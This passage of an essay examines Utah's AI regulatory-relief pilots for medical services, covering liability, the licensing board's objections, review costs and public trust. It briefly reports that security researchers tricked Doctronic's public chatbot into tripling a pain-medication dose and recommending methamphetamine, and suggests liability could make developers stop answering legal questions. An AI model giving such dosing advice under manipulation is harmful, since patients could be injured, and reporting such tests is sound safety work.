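The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes licensing rules for Nolla for 12 months but does not endorse its technology. It bars the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs. This gives Nolla a financial reason to avoid harmful mistakes, which may be more useful to a patient than a notice to check important information.

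The chance of compensation also reduces how much checking is worthwhile. If the woman with the deposit had a one in four chance of recovering her whole £2,000 from the assistant's developer, a wrong answer would cost her £1,500 on average. The lawyer's check would then be worth £67.50 instead of £90, only slightly more than the lawyer's fee.

Liability works poorly for credence goods, though. People can't claim compensation for errors they never discover, and those who do discover one may struggle to prove that it caused their loss. Liability may also make companies too cautious, because a patient who has a bad reaction is more likely to sue than one who needlessly went without treatment. A developer that had to pay for every wrong answer about tenancy law might stop answering such questions, which would hurt tenants who can't afford a lawyer.

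### Objections to Utah's approach

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the system went live. It argued that each prescription renewal requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

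State officials refused to suspend the pilot. They pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that the AI could not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. This answers the immediate worry about safety, but not whether the later stages will be safe. The board's complaint about being left out seems to have had some effect, since the state later set up a joint working group with it. The head of the AI office told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

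Besides making ordinary mistakes, an AI system can be deceived. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, but Utah's version has some separate safeguards. A high rate of agreement on honest requests is weak evidence of how a system will respond to someone trying to deceive it.

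Review of this kind is also slow and expensive. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a proposal of 20 to more than 50 pages, which outside clinical and technical experts then review. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant relief without the agency that regulates the industry. In slides, the State of Utah asks for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals. Two physicians must also review each prescription in the acne pilot's first stage, so the AI saves them little time until the state allows them to review less.

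Supporters would reply that the alternative is often a long wait or no treatment. Nolla charges $4.99 a month, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that dermatologists could spend more time on melanoma if they saw fewer routine acne cases. This argument is reasonable for a low-risk condition with well-understood treatments, but it would be weaker for an illness that is easy to mistake for something more serious.

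A general-purpose assistant would be far harder to license. The state can test an acne service against physicians because it knows what patients will ask for and which treatments the AI may choose. Nobody could review every kind of question people ask an assistant, though regulators might set rules for those most likely to cause harm, such as questions about drug doses.

Approving one service may also affect how much people trust other services, since people tend to carry some of their trust from one task to the next. A patient who gets good results from the acne app might become more willing to believe a general-purpose assistant about ibuprofen, although Utah has tested only the app.
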